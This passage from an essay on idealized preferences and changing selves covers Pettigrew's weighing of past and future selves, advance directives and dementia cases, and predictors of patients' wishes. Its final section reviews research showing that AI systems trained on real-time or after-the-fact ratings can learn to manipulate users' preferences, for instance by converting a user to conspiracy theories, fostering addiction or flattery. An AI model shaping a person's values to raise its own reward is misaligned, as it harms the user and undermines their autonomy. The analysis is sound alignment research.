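This gives up much of what made idealization attractive. Idealization appealed to Carlsmith partly because it explained how someone can be wrong about what to value, as Betty is when she mistakes a wish to impress a friend for devotion to a cause. If Betty sets the standard by choosing whether to heed her better-informed self, it seems she cannot choose wrongly. The same would be true of a man who dismissed every adviser who disapproved of his cruelty.

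Carlsmith accepts part of the objection, since he thinks such choices have to be infallible in a sense. He also admits that he has not worked out how they differ from arbitrary picking, beyond observing that people are not indifferent between the options, as they would be between two identical bales of hay. But his view still allows for many errors, because people can make mistakes in pursuing what they already value. If Harriet cares about being kind and listens only to advisers who excuse her cruelty, she is failing at something that matters to her. On this view, a man who is cruel and has no wish to be otherwise is not making a mistake. He might not be making one under the original theory either, since some wholly consistent people would probably remain cruel with full information.

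Another reader of the essay objected that nobody chooses advisers from a neutral position, because the accidents of upbringing and company that shaped the ghosts also shaped the person deciding which of them to hear. Carlsmith answered that he meant the ghosts to show that someone who takes responsibility for the decision does not need a particular set of ghosts to have already settled the answer, not to solve the problem of divergence.

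### If there is a moral truth to track

A moral realist thinks that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes to them, and can say more directly what makes one path better than another. A good path tracks the moral truth as a good watch tracks the time, a comparison Enoch (2005) makes in *Why idealize?*. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* continues his dispute with Sobel, and starts from the observation that philosophers who explain value by our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. A realist can explain the privilege, because some responses are more reliable than others.

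Realism would also answer the open questions in the cases above. If it is true, the novel's reader has either seen something true or lost sight of it. A's horror at C is no objection if C is right, just as a medieval astronomer's horror would be no objection to modern astronomy. If two routes lead to contradictory answers to the same moral question, at least one has gone wrong.

But a realist still has to find out which path tracks the truth. When the orator teaches people bad arithmetic, anyone can check it by counting pebbles. The nearest equivalent check for values is people's moral judgment, which the path itself alters. Discussing his essay with readers, Carlsmith asks why human moral beliefs should match facts that have no influence on the natural world. He finds that realists can say little except that mathematics may face the same difficulty. One reader replied that this is only weak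 evidence against realism, since there may be an answer that humans are not clever enough to have found.

Carlsmith used to hope that people could postpone the question, because reflecting seemed right whatever the answer. If a moral truth exists, reflection is their best chance of finding it, even if it may fail. If idealized attitudes determine what is valuable, they should also reflect. He has since lost confidence in this argument, mainly because he doubts that "your idealization procedure" picks out any one thing to do.

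Even if realism is true, someone may be unmoved by the truth. A realist who gives up the resonance constraint can accept this, but it is hard to accept for those who adopted full-information accounts because of that constraint. Realism also weakens the reason for consulting an improved version of the person herself. If Hannah wants to know whether God exists, the answer does not depend on her, and the best adviser is whoever has judged the evidence best, who may be a stranger. Her idealized self's advice would deserve special weight only on matters that do depend on her, such as whether she would be content in a convent.

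## Earlier and later selves: weighing them, and the precedent of advance directives

If no single self has authority over the others, an agent could give several of them a say. Groups whose members want different things make decisions all the time, and a person whose values change can treat her past, present and future selves as such a group. Doctors face a practical version of the problem when a patient with dementia seems to want something she refused while she was well.

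### A weighted sum of one person's selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes struggling for more than ten years over whether to adopt a child, partly because he thought parenthood might change what he valued. He rejects three simple answers to the question of how to choose when your values may change. Choosing whatever best satisfies the values you will have at the time gives too little weight to your present values. Letting the values you wish you had overrule the ones you do have gives those wishes too much weight, as with Viktor, who wanted to lose his tenderness for his son. Assuming that one set of values is correct for everybody requires a stronger belief in objective value than Pettigrew finds plausible.

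His own answer treats a person as a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive and decides on behalf of them all until the next self takes over. She can rely on her own beliefs about the world, because all the members want accurate beliefs and hers take account of the evidence she has. But they would have a complaint if she relied only on her own values, so she averages theirs:

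U(outcome) = α₁ × U₁(outcome) + α₂ × U₂(outcome) + …

U₁ is the value that the self at time 1 places on the outcome, and α₁ is that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. She puts the combined values into the usual expected utility formula.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. She expects that police work would teach her to value conformity more, and that she would then rate police work at 10. Conservation work would leave her values as they are. If her past selves have no weight, her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7.

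The result can also depend on how finely Aneri describes the outcomes. Pettigrew proposes describing them in enough detail that nothing left out would matter to any of her past, present or possible future selves.

### Whether a self who may never exist gets a vote

Suppose that Hannah, still an atheist at thirty, could enter a convent, and that she knows convent life would convert her. The two selves rate the two lives as follows:

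| | Convent life | Secular life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hannah now | 2 | 8 |
| Hannah if she converts | 10 | 1 |

Let w be the weight given to the present Hannah's ratings. If both selves rate both lives, the convent scores 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w, and secular life scores 8w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 7w. The convent scores higher when 10 − 8w > 1 + 7w, that is, when w is below 0.6.

But if Hannah stays out of the convent, the convert never exists. Her later self is then an atheist who still rates secular life at 8, so secular life scores 8 whatever the weights. The convent scores 10 − 8w, which is greater than 8 only if w is below 0.25. At w = 0.4, she should enter the convent if the convert's ratings count for both lives, and stay out if they count only for the convert's own life.

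Pettigrew lets a later self judge only the life in which she exists. He defends this with an example involving two pills. Pill A makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, while pill B makes you hate both, though you hate the chocolate slightly less. A cafeteria offers pill A followed by lemon sorbet, or pill B followed by chocolate ice cream. Whichever you choose, you will prefer chocolate to lemon. But you should obviously choose the lemon, because you will love it. So it doesn't matter how a later self compares her dessert with the one she didn't get.

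The same reasoning suggests that if Hannah remains an atheist, her decision lets nobody down, because the convert who would miss the convent never exists. One could object that Hannah should still hear the convert's criticism of secular life before committing herself to it. That is a good reason to listen to the convert's arguments, but a weaker reason to add her score of 1 to the total, since the score measures how secular life would suit someone who is not going to lead it.

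This choice also determines whether an idealized self has a vote. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of the dehydrated traveler, never exists, whatever Lonnie drinks. If only selves on the path a person actually takes can vote, Lonnie-Plus cannot, and he can affect the decision only by supplying information. To count his vote, a defender of idealization has to let merely possible selves vote, and then has the same trouble choosing among them as the designers of Hannah's parliament.

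### Putting two selves on one scale

These sums have the same problem as adding up the scores of Hannah's advisers, because a point may not mean the same to both selves. Pettigrew describes a standard way to put numbers on one person's values. The person's worst outcome is scored 0 and her best 10, and life in a convent is scored by finding the gamble between those two that she considers exactly as good. If that gamble is a 20 percent chance of the best outcome and an 80 percent chance of the worst, the convent is worth 2 to her. But the endpoints are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the method does not show how to convert one self's points into another's.

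The choice of scale for the convert's ratings has a large effect. The table shows the present Hannah's weight below which the convent wins:

| Convert's ratings of convent and secular life | If she rates both lives | If she rates only her own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 20 and 2 (doubled) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 15 and 6 (5 points added) | 0.6 | 0.54 |

Adding 5 points makes no difference if the convert rates both lives, because both totals rise equally. If she rates only the convent, only the convent's total rises. Leaving out merely possible selves therefore makes the comparison harder. Besides knowing how large the difference between the two lives is for each self, Hannah has to know how good each life is for the self who leads it, on a scale that both selves share.

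Pettigrew examines several proposals for finding such a scale. Harsanyi proposed imagining yourself as each person in turn and asking which it is better to be, for example the atheist in her study or the nun in her chapel. Hannah would have to imagine the nun's point of view accurately, which Paul thinks people cannot do across a transformation.

The "zero-one rule" scores each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that if a man, Michael, kept imagining more horrible tortures, the rule would imply that he valued lemon ice cream more each time, because it had moved further from the bottom of his scale. The rule also makes Hannah's decision too easy. If convent life and secular life were each self's best and worst outcomes, and her present self had weight w, the convent would score 1 − w and secular life would score 1, so her present self's preference would prevail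 with any weight above zero.

Another proposal, which the philosopher Jacob Ross made for comparing moral theories, is to find two outcomes that both sides value equally and use them to fix the scale. For Hannah, these might be a broken leg and a good night's sleep. But a nun may offer up her pain to God, so a broken leg may not be the same to her as it was to the atheist. Pettigrew thinks none of the standard proposals works for a person's selves, and defends a related one that matches intervals between outcomes.

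### How much weight each self gets

According to Pettigrew, rationality places few limits on the weights a person gives her earlier and later selves, and the limits he does find are closer to moral requirements. He offers considerations she may want to take into account rather than a formula. The main one is connectedness, the direct links between two selves. They may share memories, beliefs or values, or the later self may benefit from the earlier self's sacrifices. He does not think a person has to give all her selves equal weight, because she might then feel alienated from her own decisions.

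The nun would remember Hannah's childhood but share few of her central values. At a threshold of 0.25, the convent is the better choice only if the nun gets more than three times the present Hannah's weight. Weights based on connectedness are unlikely to give her that much, so on Pettigrew's approach Hannah would probably not enter the convent.

The answer also depends on how one counts selves. If each of the forty years that Hannah might spend as a nun counts as a separate self with the same weight as the self who decides, her present self has a weight of 1/41, or about 0.02, and the weighing strongly favors the convent. Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that every outcome contains the same number of selves, and leaves other cases for future work.

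Brandt thought it would be strange to base decisions partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees. In his example, Blandine always wanted to explore human emotion through music, and she gave up time with her friends to practice and to study so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study particle physics. She has an offer to do so only because of the work her earlier selves did for the sake of music. Pettigrew thinks she may give those selves' wishes some weight, just as a young woman deciding whether to go to university may consider what her late grandmother, who worked hard to educate her, would have wanted.

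In another of Pettigrew's cases, Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, is terrified on his deathbed and asks for a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that terror is interfering with his ability to act on them, much as someone who cares about her health may still eat chocolate. Brenda converts while looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà* in Rome. On the way home she is in a car accident, and, dying in the hospital, she too asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks her values have really changed, so he would say she should have one. Both patients make the same request, so before weighing their earlier and later selves, a nurse would have to judge whether each request came from a new self or from the old one in distress.

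### Judging a life by the self who leads it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, discusses someone considering marriage who knows that if she marries, she will prefer being single, and if she stays single, she will prefer being married. Bykvist argues that the choice should depend on how she would feel about each life while leading it, not on how she would feel about it if she never led it.

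Suppose, with invented numbers, that as a wife she would rate marriage at 4 and single life at 7, and that as a single woman she would rate single life at 5 and marriage at 6. On Bykvist's view, the 7 and the 6 don't count, because each is her rating of a life she would not be leading. She should compare 4 with 5 and stay single, although she will sometimes wish she had married.

For Hannah the same comparison is 10 against 8, which favors the convent. It leaves out her present rating of 2, so she would be entering the convent because of an enthusiasm she doesn't have and regards as a mistake. Pettigrew's rule gives the same result if the present self has no weight. His weights let Hannah take account of her future contentment without making it decisive.

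All this assumes that a person stops to decide. Edna Ullmann-Margalit questioned that assumption, and a 2021 post on Oxford University Press's blog points out that she wrote about these choices before Paul did. Her essay *Big Decisions*, first published in 2006, suggests that decision theory works only for middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies.

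Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways people make the biggest changes in their lives. In *opting*, someone knowingly makes a transformative choice that she can't take back, such as emigrating, and the life she gave up stays on her mind. In *converting*, she feels she has no real alternative, as Saul presumably did on the road to Damascus. In *drifting*, she carries on as usual, one small step at a time, and realizes only later that she has become someone else. Ullmann-Margalit had already contrasted opting with the other two in *Opting*, a summary of her research from 1984–85.

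A weighted sum suits opting, because the person knows that she is choosing and can consult her ratings. Saul had no moment at which he knew he was choosing. Someone who drifts could weigh her selves at many moments but has no particular reason to do so at one rather than another. An agent acting for her would have to pick a moment, and the result would depend on which it picked, because her ratings would change over time.

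Pettigrew has also applied his account to people who steer the choices of others. A common test of a *nudge*, a small change in how somebody presents options, is whether the person nudged approves of it by her own standards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that if a nudge leads her into a transformative experience, she may approve afterwards only because her values have changed. Pettigrew therefore looks for a test that takes both her earlier and later values into account. In research on objectives for AI systems, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites his proposal in its case against freezing people's preferences.

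### Deciding for patients who can no longer decide

Medicine has established rules for acting on behalf of someone who has changed. An *advance directive*, or advance decision, is a written statement in which a person accepts or refuses particular treatments in case she later cannot decide for herself. If she has left no directive and named nobody to decide for her, doctors and courts consider what she would have wanted, given her own values, and act in her best interests if they can't find that out (Dowie 2024, *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*). Lawyers call the search for what she would have wanted the *substituted-judgment standard*.

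Courts have sometimes described this standard in terms that resemble full-information accounts of a person's good. In 1976, the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose father wanted doctors to disconnect her respirator. The court imagined her miraculously lucid for a while, aware that her condition was irreversible and that she would soon return to it, and concluded that in that state she could choose to stop the treatment.

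In 1977, the highest court in Massachusetts went further in the case of Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukemia and a lifelong, profound intellectual disability. It asked what he would choose if he were competent, taking into account that he was not and never would be. This is very close to Railton's question about what A+ would want for A, and it has a similar difficulty. People could extrapolate from opinions Quinlan had once held, but Saikewicz had never been able to form a view about chemotherapy, so the competent Saikewicz was largely the court's invention.

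Advance directives work mainly as refusals. Dowie notes that doctors have no duty to give treatment they consider futile, even if a patient asked for it in advance. Yudkowsky wanted a similar asymmetry in CEV, where a distant future self's verdict would count more as a warning than as an instruction to act.

Dowie argues that doctors should obey an advance directive, even though the person who signed it is in a sense no longer there, because the directive is like a contract. Doctors offer care, patients accept it on certain terms, and the agreement can take effect after the patient has lost her mental capacity, just as a life insurance policy takes effect after the insured person has died. Dowie answers the objection that the later patient never accepted the terms by saying that she keeps the same social and legal identity as the woman who signed, through her body and her relationships. The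 comparison with insurance is strained, however, because a dead person loses nothing when the insurer pays, whereas a patient with dementia may lose a life that she is enjoying.

### Margo and her critics

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made one such patient, Margo, famous in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, painted much the same picture every day, enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and struck a medical student who visited her as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin supposes that years earlier, when she was competent, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she then gets pneumonia, should doctors give her antibiotics?

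Dworkin thinks they should follow the document. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what a person thinks makes her life as a whole a success. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but in his view she still has an interest in how it goes, and only the woman who signed could say what that interest was. He thinks respecting her autonomy means letting her shape her life, including its end, according to her own character.

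The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people take life as it comes and don't think of it as a story that needs the right ending. People who sign directives may also know little about dementia and not expect to be content living with it. A competent patient who refuses a treatment can change her mind when she learns more, but Margo can't revise her document. Dresser concluded that doctors should attend to the interests of the patient in front of them. She had argued earlier, drawing on Parfit, that a patient with few psychological links to the author of a directive may be a different person whom the author has no right to bind.

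Dowie sides with Dworkin, partly by changing the example. If Margo spent her days screaming, perhaps because of terrifying delusions, Dowie suggests that a quick death might be kinder. That is probably true, but treatment would then be against the present patient's interests too, so the case doesn't help decide between her and the earlier Margo. Dowie's other argument, that a contented Margo may suffer badly as the disease progresses, is more relevant because it concerns what the present patient has to gain from treatment.

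In Pettigrew's terms, Dworkin gives nearly all the weight to a past self and Dresser gives it to the present one. In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska proposed looking at what the present patient can still do. She discussed a man with Alzheimer's who had little interest in the activities at his day center but was proud to be helping a scientist with research. He could no longer plan much, but he still valued something, and Jaworska thought his caregivers should help him act on it. If she is right, a patient who can no longer run his own life can still be entitled to have his values respected.

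Jeff McMahan defends earlier values for a different reason from Dworkin's. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, examines his example of a woman in the early stages of Alzheimer's who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work. She believes living with dementia would be so degrading that it would be worse than ceasing to exist. McMahan thinks her directive should prevail over her later wishes because we should respect a full life with "deep prudential unity", the strong psychological ties that give people reason to care about their own futures.

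Ott objects that those ties are weak between the woman who signs the directive and the patient she becomes, so the directive's authority should weaken with them. This is a serious problem for McMahan, because the people who most need a directive are those whose ties to their earlier selves have weakened most. Ott's own solution is that the organism now in the hospital bed made the decision when it was a person. That explains whose directive it is, but someone who gives priority to Margo's present contentment could accept this and still ask why her earlier decision should outweigh it.

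### The nobleman's promise

Parfit's Russian nobleman keeps all his mental powers and loses only his ideals. He is a young socialist in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who begs her as a corrupted later self.

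In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But Pettigrew reports Parfit's view that the person granting the release must be both the same person who received the promise and strongly connected psychologically to that earlier self. If the connection has gone, the wife may feel that she made her promise to a young man who can no longer release her. Parfit had also argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that weaker connectedness can reduce the force of past commitments. The older man might therefore ask why, if he is too distant from his younger self to release his wife, a stranger's document should decide what happens to his land.

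The wife's refusal seems admirable partly because most readers approve of giving land to peasants. Suppose the young man had instead been a fierce nationalist who made her promise never to let him forgive his sister for marrying a foreigner. At fifty he longs to see his sister, and his wife holds him to the promise. The structure is the same, but few people would think she was serving the real man. If the promise binds her only in the land case, the reason is something other than which self came first.

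In Pettigrew's milder version, Fernando can irrevocably assign 10 percent of his pension to charity, although he knows that after he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Both sets of values are decent, so it is much harder to see either the earlier or the later Fernando as corrupted.

### How well relatives predict what patients want

The substituted-judgment standard works only if somebody can tell what the patient would have wanted, and that person is usually a relative. Researchers test relatives by asking patients who can still answer which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and separately asking a relative to guess the answers. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68 percent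 of the time. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

Many of the questions called for a yes or no, so someone answering at random would have been right about half the time, and knowing the patient helped less than one might hope. In a randomized trial that Peter Ditto and colleagues published in 2001, older patients wrote instructions about life-sustaining treatment, and some discussed them with the surrogate who would decide for them. Their surrogates' predictions were no more accurate than those of surrogates in a control group. Other research suggests that relatives tend to attribute their own preferences to the patient.

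Later work has found much the same. In 2016 Karen Harrison Dening and colleagues studied 60 people with early dementia and their family carers, and found low to moderate agreement between patients and carers about end-of-life treatment.

Some of the error may come from patients changing their minds. In 2014 Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed research on whether people's wishes about end-of-life care change over time. In most of the studies, more than 70 percent of preferences were stable, but a sizable minority changed. A relative who remembered exactly what a patient wanted two years ago would still be wrong about some of her present wishes.

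Patients may care less than researchers do about how accurately others predict their wishes. In two American studies of seriously ill and very old hospital patients, published in 2000, more than 70 percent said that if they lost the ability to decide, they would rather have their family and doctor make decisions about resuscitation than follow their own earlier preferences. These patients accepted in advance that their family and doctor might choose differently than they would have.

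### Software that predicts patients' preferences

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler suggested in 2007 that a statistical rule might predict patients' wishes as accurately as relatives do. Their rule was based on the finding that most people say they would want treatment if it offered at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again, and it matched patients' answers about as often as relatives did. Wendler and the bioethicist Annette Rid later developed the idea of a *patient preference predictor*, which would estimate a patient's wishes from the preferences of people with similar characteristics, such as age or religion.

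The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that such a predictor relies on bare statistics about a group, a problem similar to the one Moss raised about parenthood. A defender can answer that doctors have to do something, and that a relative's guess may have no better basis.

In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalized version. They would train a large language model on a patient's own writing, such as emails, blog posts and social media messages, and perhaps on records of her past treatment choices. The model would then predict what she would choose now. They argued that this was technically feasible and ethically desirable, but did not test such a system on incapacitated patients. A personalized model withstands Sharadin's objection better than group statistics do, because its evidence comes from the patient herself.

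It also has to deal with her changing selves. Suppose Hannah converted at forty-five and wrote four-fifths of her emails before then. A model trained on all of them would probably give a good deal of weight to the atheist she used to be. If its designers used only her last five years of email, they would leave out most of the woman her relatives remember. By choosing which years to include, they would be choosing weights for her selves, perhaps without noticing. Under Pettigrew's theory, they would at least have to state those weights, which Hannah could have set herself when she agreed to have such a model.

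### Dementia takes abilities away and idealization adds them

Margo's earlier self could understand the question about antibiotics, and her later self can't. Doctors who follow her directive are following a self who is both earlier and more capable, so the practice doesn't show which of these gives the directive its authority. In idealization, the more capable self comes later. If the directive's authority comes from capability, the practice supports deferring to an idealized self. If it comes from a person's right to decide in advance what happens to her, the practice supports the actual self, who can refuse to let a wiser successor overrule her.

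The law on patients who can still decide is more informative. A competent patient can generally withdraw her directive at any time, so a competent later self prevails over an earlier one. The later patient prevails because she is actually there and says that she has changed her mind, so the rule supports the idealized self less than it seems to.

Doctors have no similar permission to follow a hypothetical patient's wishes over the actual patient's. Dowie quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1914 ruling that a surgeon who operates on a competent adult without consent commits an assault. The surgeon may explain the facts to her, but if she still refuses, he may not operate, even if he is right that she would agree if she knew as much about her tumor as he does. Doctors ask what a patient would choose only when she cannot answer for herself, and even then they rely on values she used to hold, except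 in unusual cases such as Saikewicz's.

The evidence about accuracy doesn't carry over either. Researchers could calculate that relatives were right 68 percent of the time because the patients could still answer the questions themselves. If a machine predicted what Hannah would think after five centuries of study, nobody could ask that Hannah whether the prediction was correct.

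## Which self an AI system's objective should count

Nobody suspected Margo's doctors of causing her dementia, but an AI assistant that someone consults every day can cause some of the changes in that person that it then has to respond to. Its *objective*, the quantity its developers train it to maximize, may reward it for changes that make the person easier to please.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Eventually she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. So far this is a milder version of the Russian nobleman's case. But suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her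 more than encouraging good habits. The assistant would then have helped create the Alice who wants fast food. She is satisfied, but the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

### A decision process in which the person can change

Engineers often model a system that acts over time as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of *states* the world can be in and a set of *actions* the system can take. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the *horizon*. For a chess program, the reward could be 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, and no move changes what counts as winning.

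For an assistant, the rewards have to come from people. Developers use a person's choices or ratings to estimate how highly she would rate each possible step, and they usually assume that her ratings won't change. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a set of *cognitive states*, each of which includes everything in the person that affects her ratings, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods.

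Each cognitive state, written θ, has its own reward function, which scores every possible step, including steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. The transition function gives the probability of her next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world, so an action can change the cognitive state from which she rates later actions.

The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the person's ratings in every cognitive state they could reach. The designer then has to decide which state's ratings count. If one policy is best in every state, the designer can choose it without making that decision.

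Because cognitive states include beliefs, a simple mistake can produce ambiguity. The woman who thinks the glass holds water wants the agent to hand it to her, but she would not want it if she knew it held bleach. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should not normally count as a change in what someone wants. But they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two when estimating a person's rewards, much as Carlsmith doubted that human values are a separate part of the mind.

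### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, but he returns to his old self if the system then leaves him alone for a step. The old Bob rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10, while the converted Bob rates them at 100 and −100.

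One natural objective lets the person rate each moment as he is at that moment, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. If the system exposes Bob at every one of H steps, the first exposure costs 100, because the old Bob is still there to rate it. Each later one earns 100 from the converted Bob. The total is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100H − 200

Leaving Bob alone earns 10 per step, or 10H over H steps. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and exposing him to conspiracy theories scores 0. Over three steps, the scores are 30 and 100, so over three or more steps, a system that maximizes real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

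Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for simple cases in which the system can permanently change the person, so the problem does not depend on Bob's particular numbers. If her average reward after the change would be higher than the best average she could have had without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will change her, provided the horizon is long enough. Making the change loses a limited amount of reward, while the gain continues for as long as she lives with it.

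Other choices of judge give other totals for the same three steps:

| Whose ratings count | Expose Bob three times | Leave him alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he is at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |
| The converted Bob, whatever happens | 300 | −300 |

A defender of real-time reward could argue that the conversion is acceptable because Bob will enjoy his new life. The defender might add that if the old Bob minded enough, he would rate the first exposure much lower than −100, in proportion to the time he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to outweigh this, and the old Bob could respond in turn, without end. This is a good reply to anyone who adjusts the ratings until they add up to the result he wants. It is less effective against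 someone who thinks there is one correct set of ratings, though he would have to find it, and that requires the common scale for different selves that Pettigrew had such trouble constructing.

Diana's case shows why ratings alone cannot determine which self an AI system's objective should count. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she would be tired. Bob's ratings are identical, but many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want anyone to convert Bob.

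Carroll and colleagues conclude that no general rule based only on the mathematical structure can give both answers. One could add facts missing from the mathematical description, such as that exercise is healthy and the theories are false. They agree that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could supply everything relevant for a system that deals with all of life.

### Eight objectives

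Let r(θ, t) be the rating that the person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. Four of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare add up these ratings over the whole period, and differ only in whose they are:

- Initial reward is the sum of r(θ₀, t), where θ₀ is her cognitive state at the start.
- Real-time reward is the sum of r(θₜ, t), where θₜ is her cognitive state at step t.
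- Final reward is the sum of r(θₑ, t), where θₑ is her cognitive state at the end.
- Privileged reward is the sum of r(θₚ, t), where θₚ is one cognitive state that the designer has chosen as the right judge.

Under initial reward, nothing the system does can change whose ratings count. But if the developers learn Bob's ratings when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again later may not help, since the converted Bob would repeat what he said before.

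If the objective is final reward, the system converts Bob even if it has only one step, because the converted Bob rates the exposure that changed him at 100. This objective trains the system to get Bob's approval afterwards, which is as easy to produce here as in Carlsmith's examples.

According to Carroll and colleagues, common training methods resemble these objectives, given some simplifying assumptions. A recommender system that learns to maximize clicks over time is close to maximizing real-time reward. Developers of language models often ask people to compare answers after reading them. This is closer to final reward, because the answers have already affected the reader. That may be one reason such models flatter people.

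The remaining four objectives try to reduce or control the system's influence:

- *Natural shifts reward* uses the ratings the person would have had at each step if the system had done nothing.
- *Constrained real-time reward* adds up real-time ratings, but allows only policies under which her cognitive states develop exactly as they would have done without the system.
- *Myopic reward* counts only the next step.
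- *ParetoUD* allows only policies that every self she could become rates at least as highly as inaction. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability".

Myopic reward removes a system's motive for influence that brings reward only later. But a myopic system will use clickbait, because a misleading headline wins a click now even though it leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A system with a longer horizon will avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile to convert Bob or to get a user addicted, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably prevents harmful influence.

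Their other main example, adapted from Parfit, is Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life. The table shows what the best policy under each objective does to the old Bob and the ambitious Derek:

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- |
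| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Real-time reward | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step, then stops |
| Privileged reward, judged by the old Bob and the ambitious Derek | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
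| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward has an especially odd effect on Derek. The assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, presumably because he will then recover his ambition and approve of all the time he spent hating his life. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harm in both cases, but only by leaving both men alone.

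### The idealized self as privileged judge

Carroll and colleagues apply CEV to a single person and classify it as privileged reward, because it treats one set of ratings as correct. They consider two ways to learn what ratings she would give if she were fully informed and unbiased, and think neither works in practice. One is to work back from the biased ratings she gives now, which requires knowing all the ways she goes wrong. The other is to put her in ideal conditions and ask, which nobody can do.

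A person's behavior alone does not show what she wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on this problem. Someone's behavior can fit the theory that she is trying, imperfectly, to get what she wants just as well as the absurd theory that she is trying to avoid it. Even a rule that favors simpler theories does not rule out the absurd one. A woman reaching for bleach might want bleach, or she might want water and have mistaken the bleach for it. We know which is more likely because we already know a lot about what people want, and a machine would need similar assumptions before it could start extrapolating.

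For simplicity, Carroll and colleagues consider only *reachable* cognitive states, meaning those that at least one policy has some chance of producing. Lonnie-Plus, with his complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, is not reachable. Adding him to the model would not change most of the eight objectives, because they use only selves that might occur. He can matter only if the designer chooses him as the privileged judge or gives him one veto among many under ParetoUD.

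Choosing an idealized self as judge does not guarantee that the actual person will become more like that self. Suppose an idealized Derek, who knows exactly what a poet's life is like, still thinks poetry is worth the misery. A system that maximizes the idealized Derek's ratings pushes the actual Derek into poetry. The actual Derek then hates it, rates each step at −10, and no longer shares the values behind the idealized Derek's ratings. The circumstances a judge rates most highly may destroy the judge's values in the person who lives in them.

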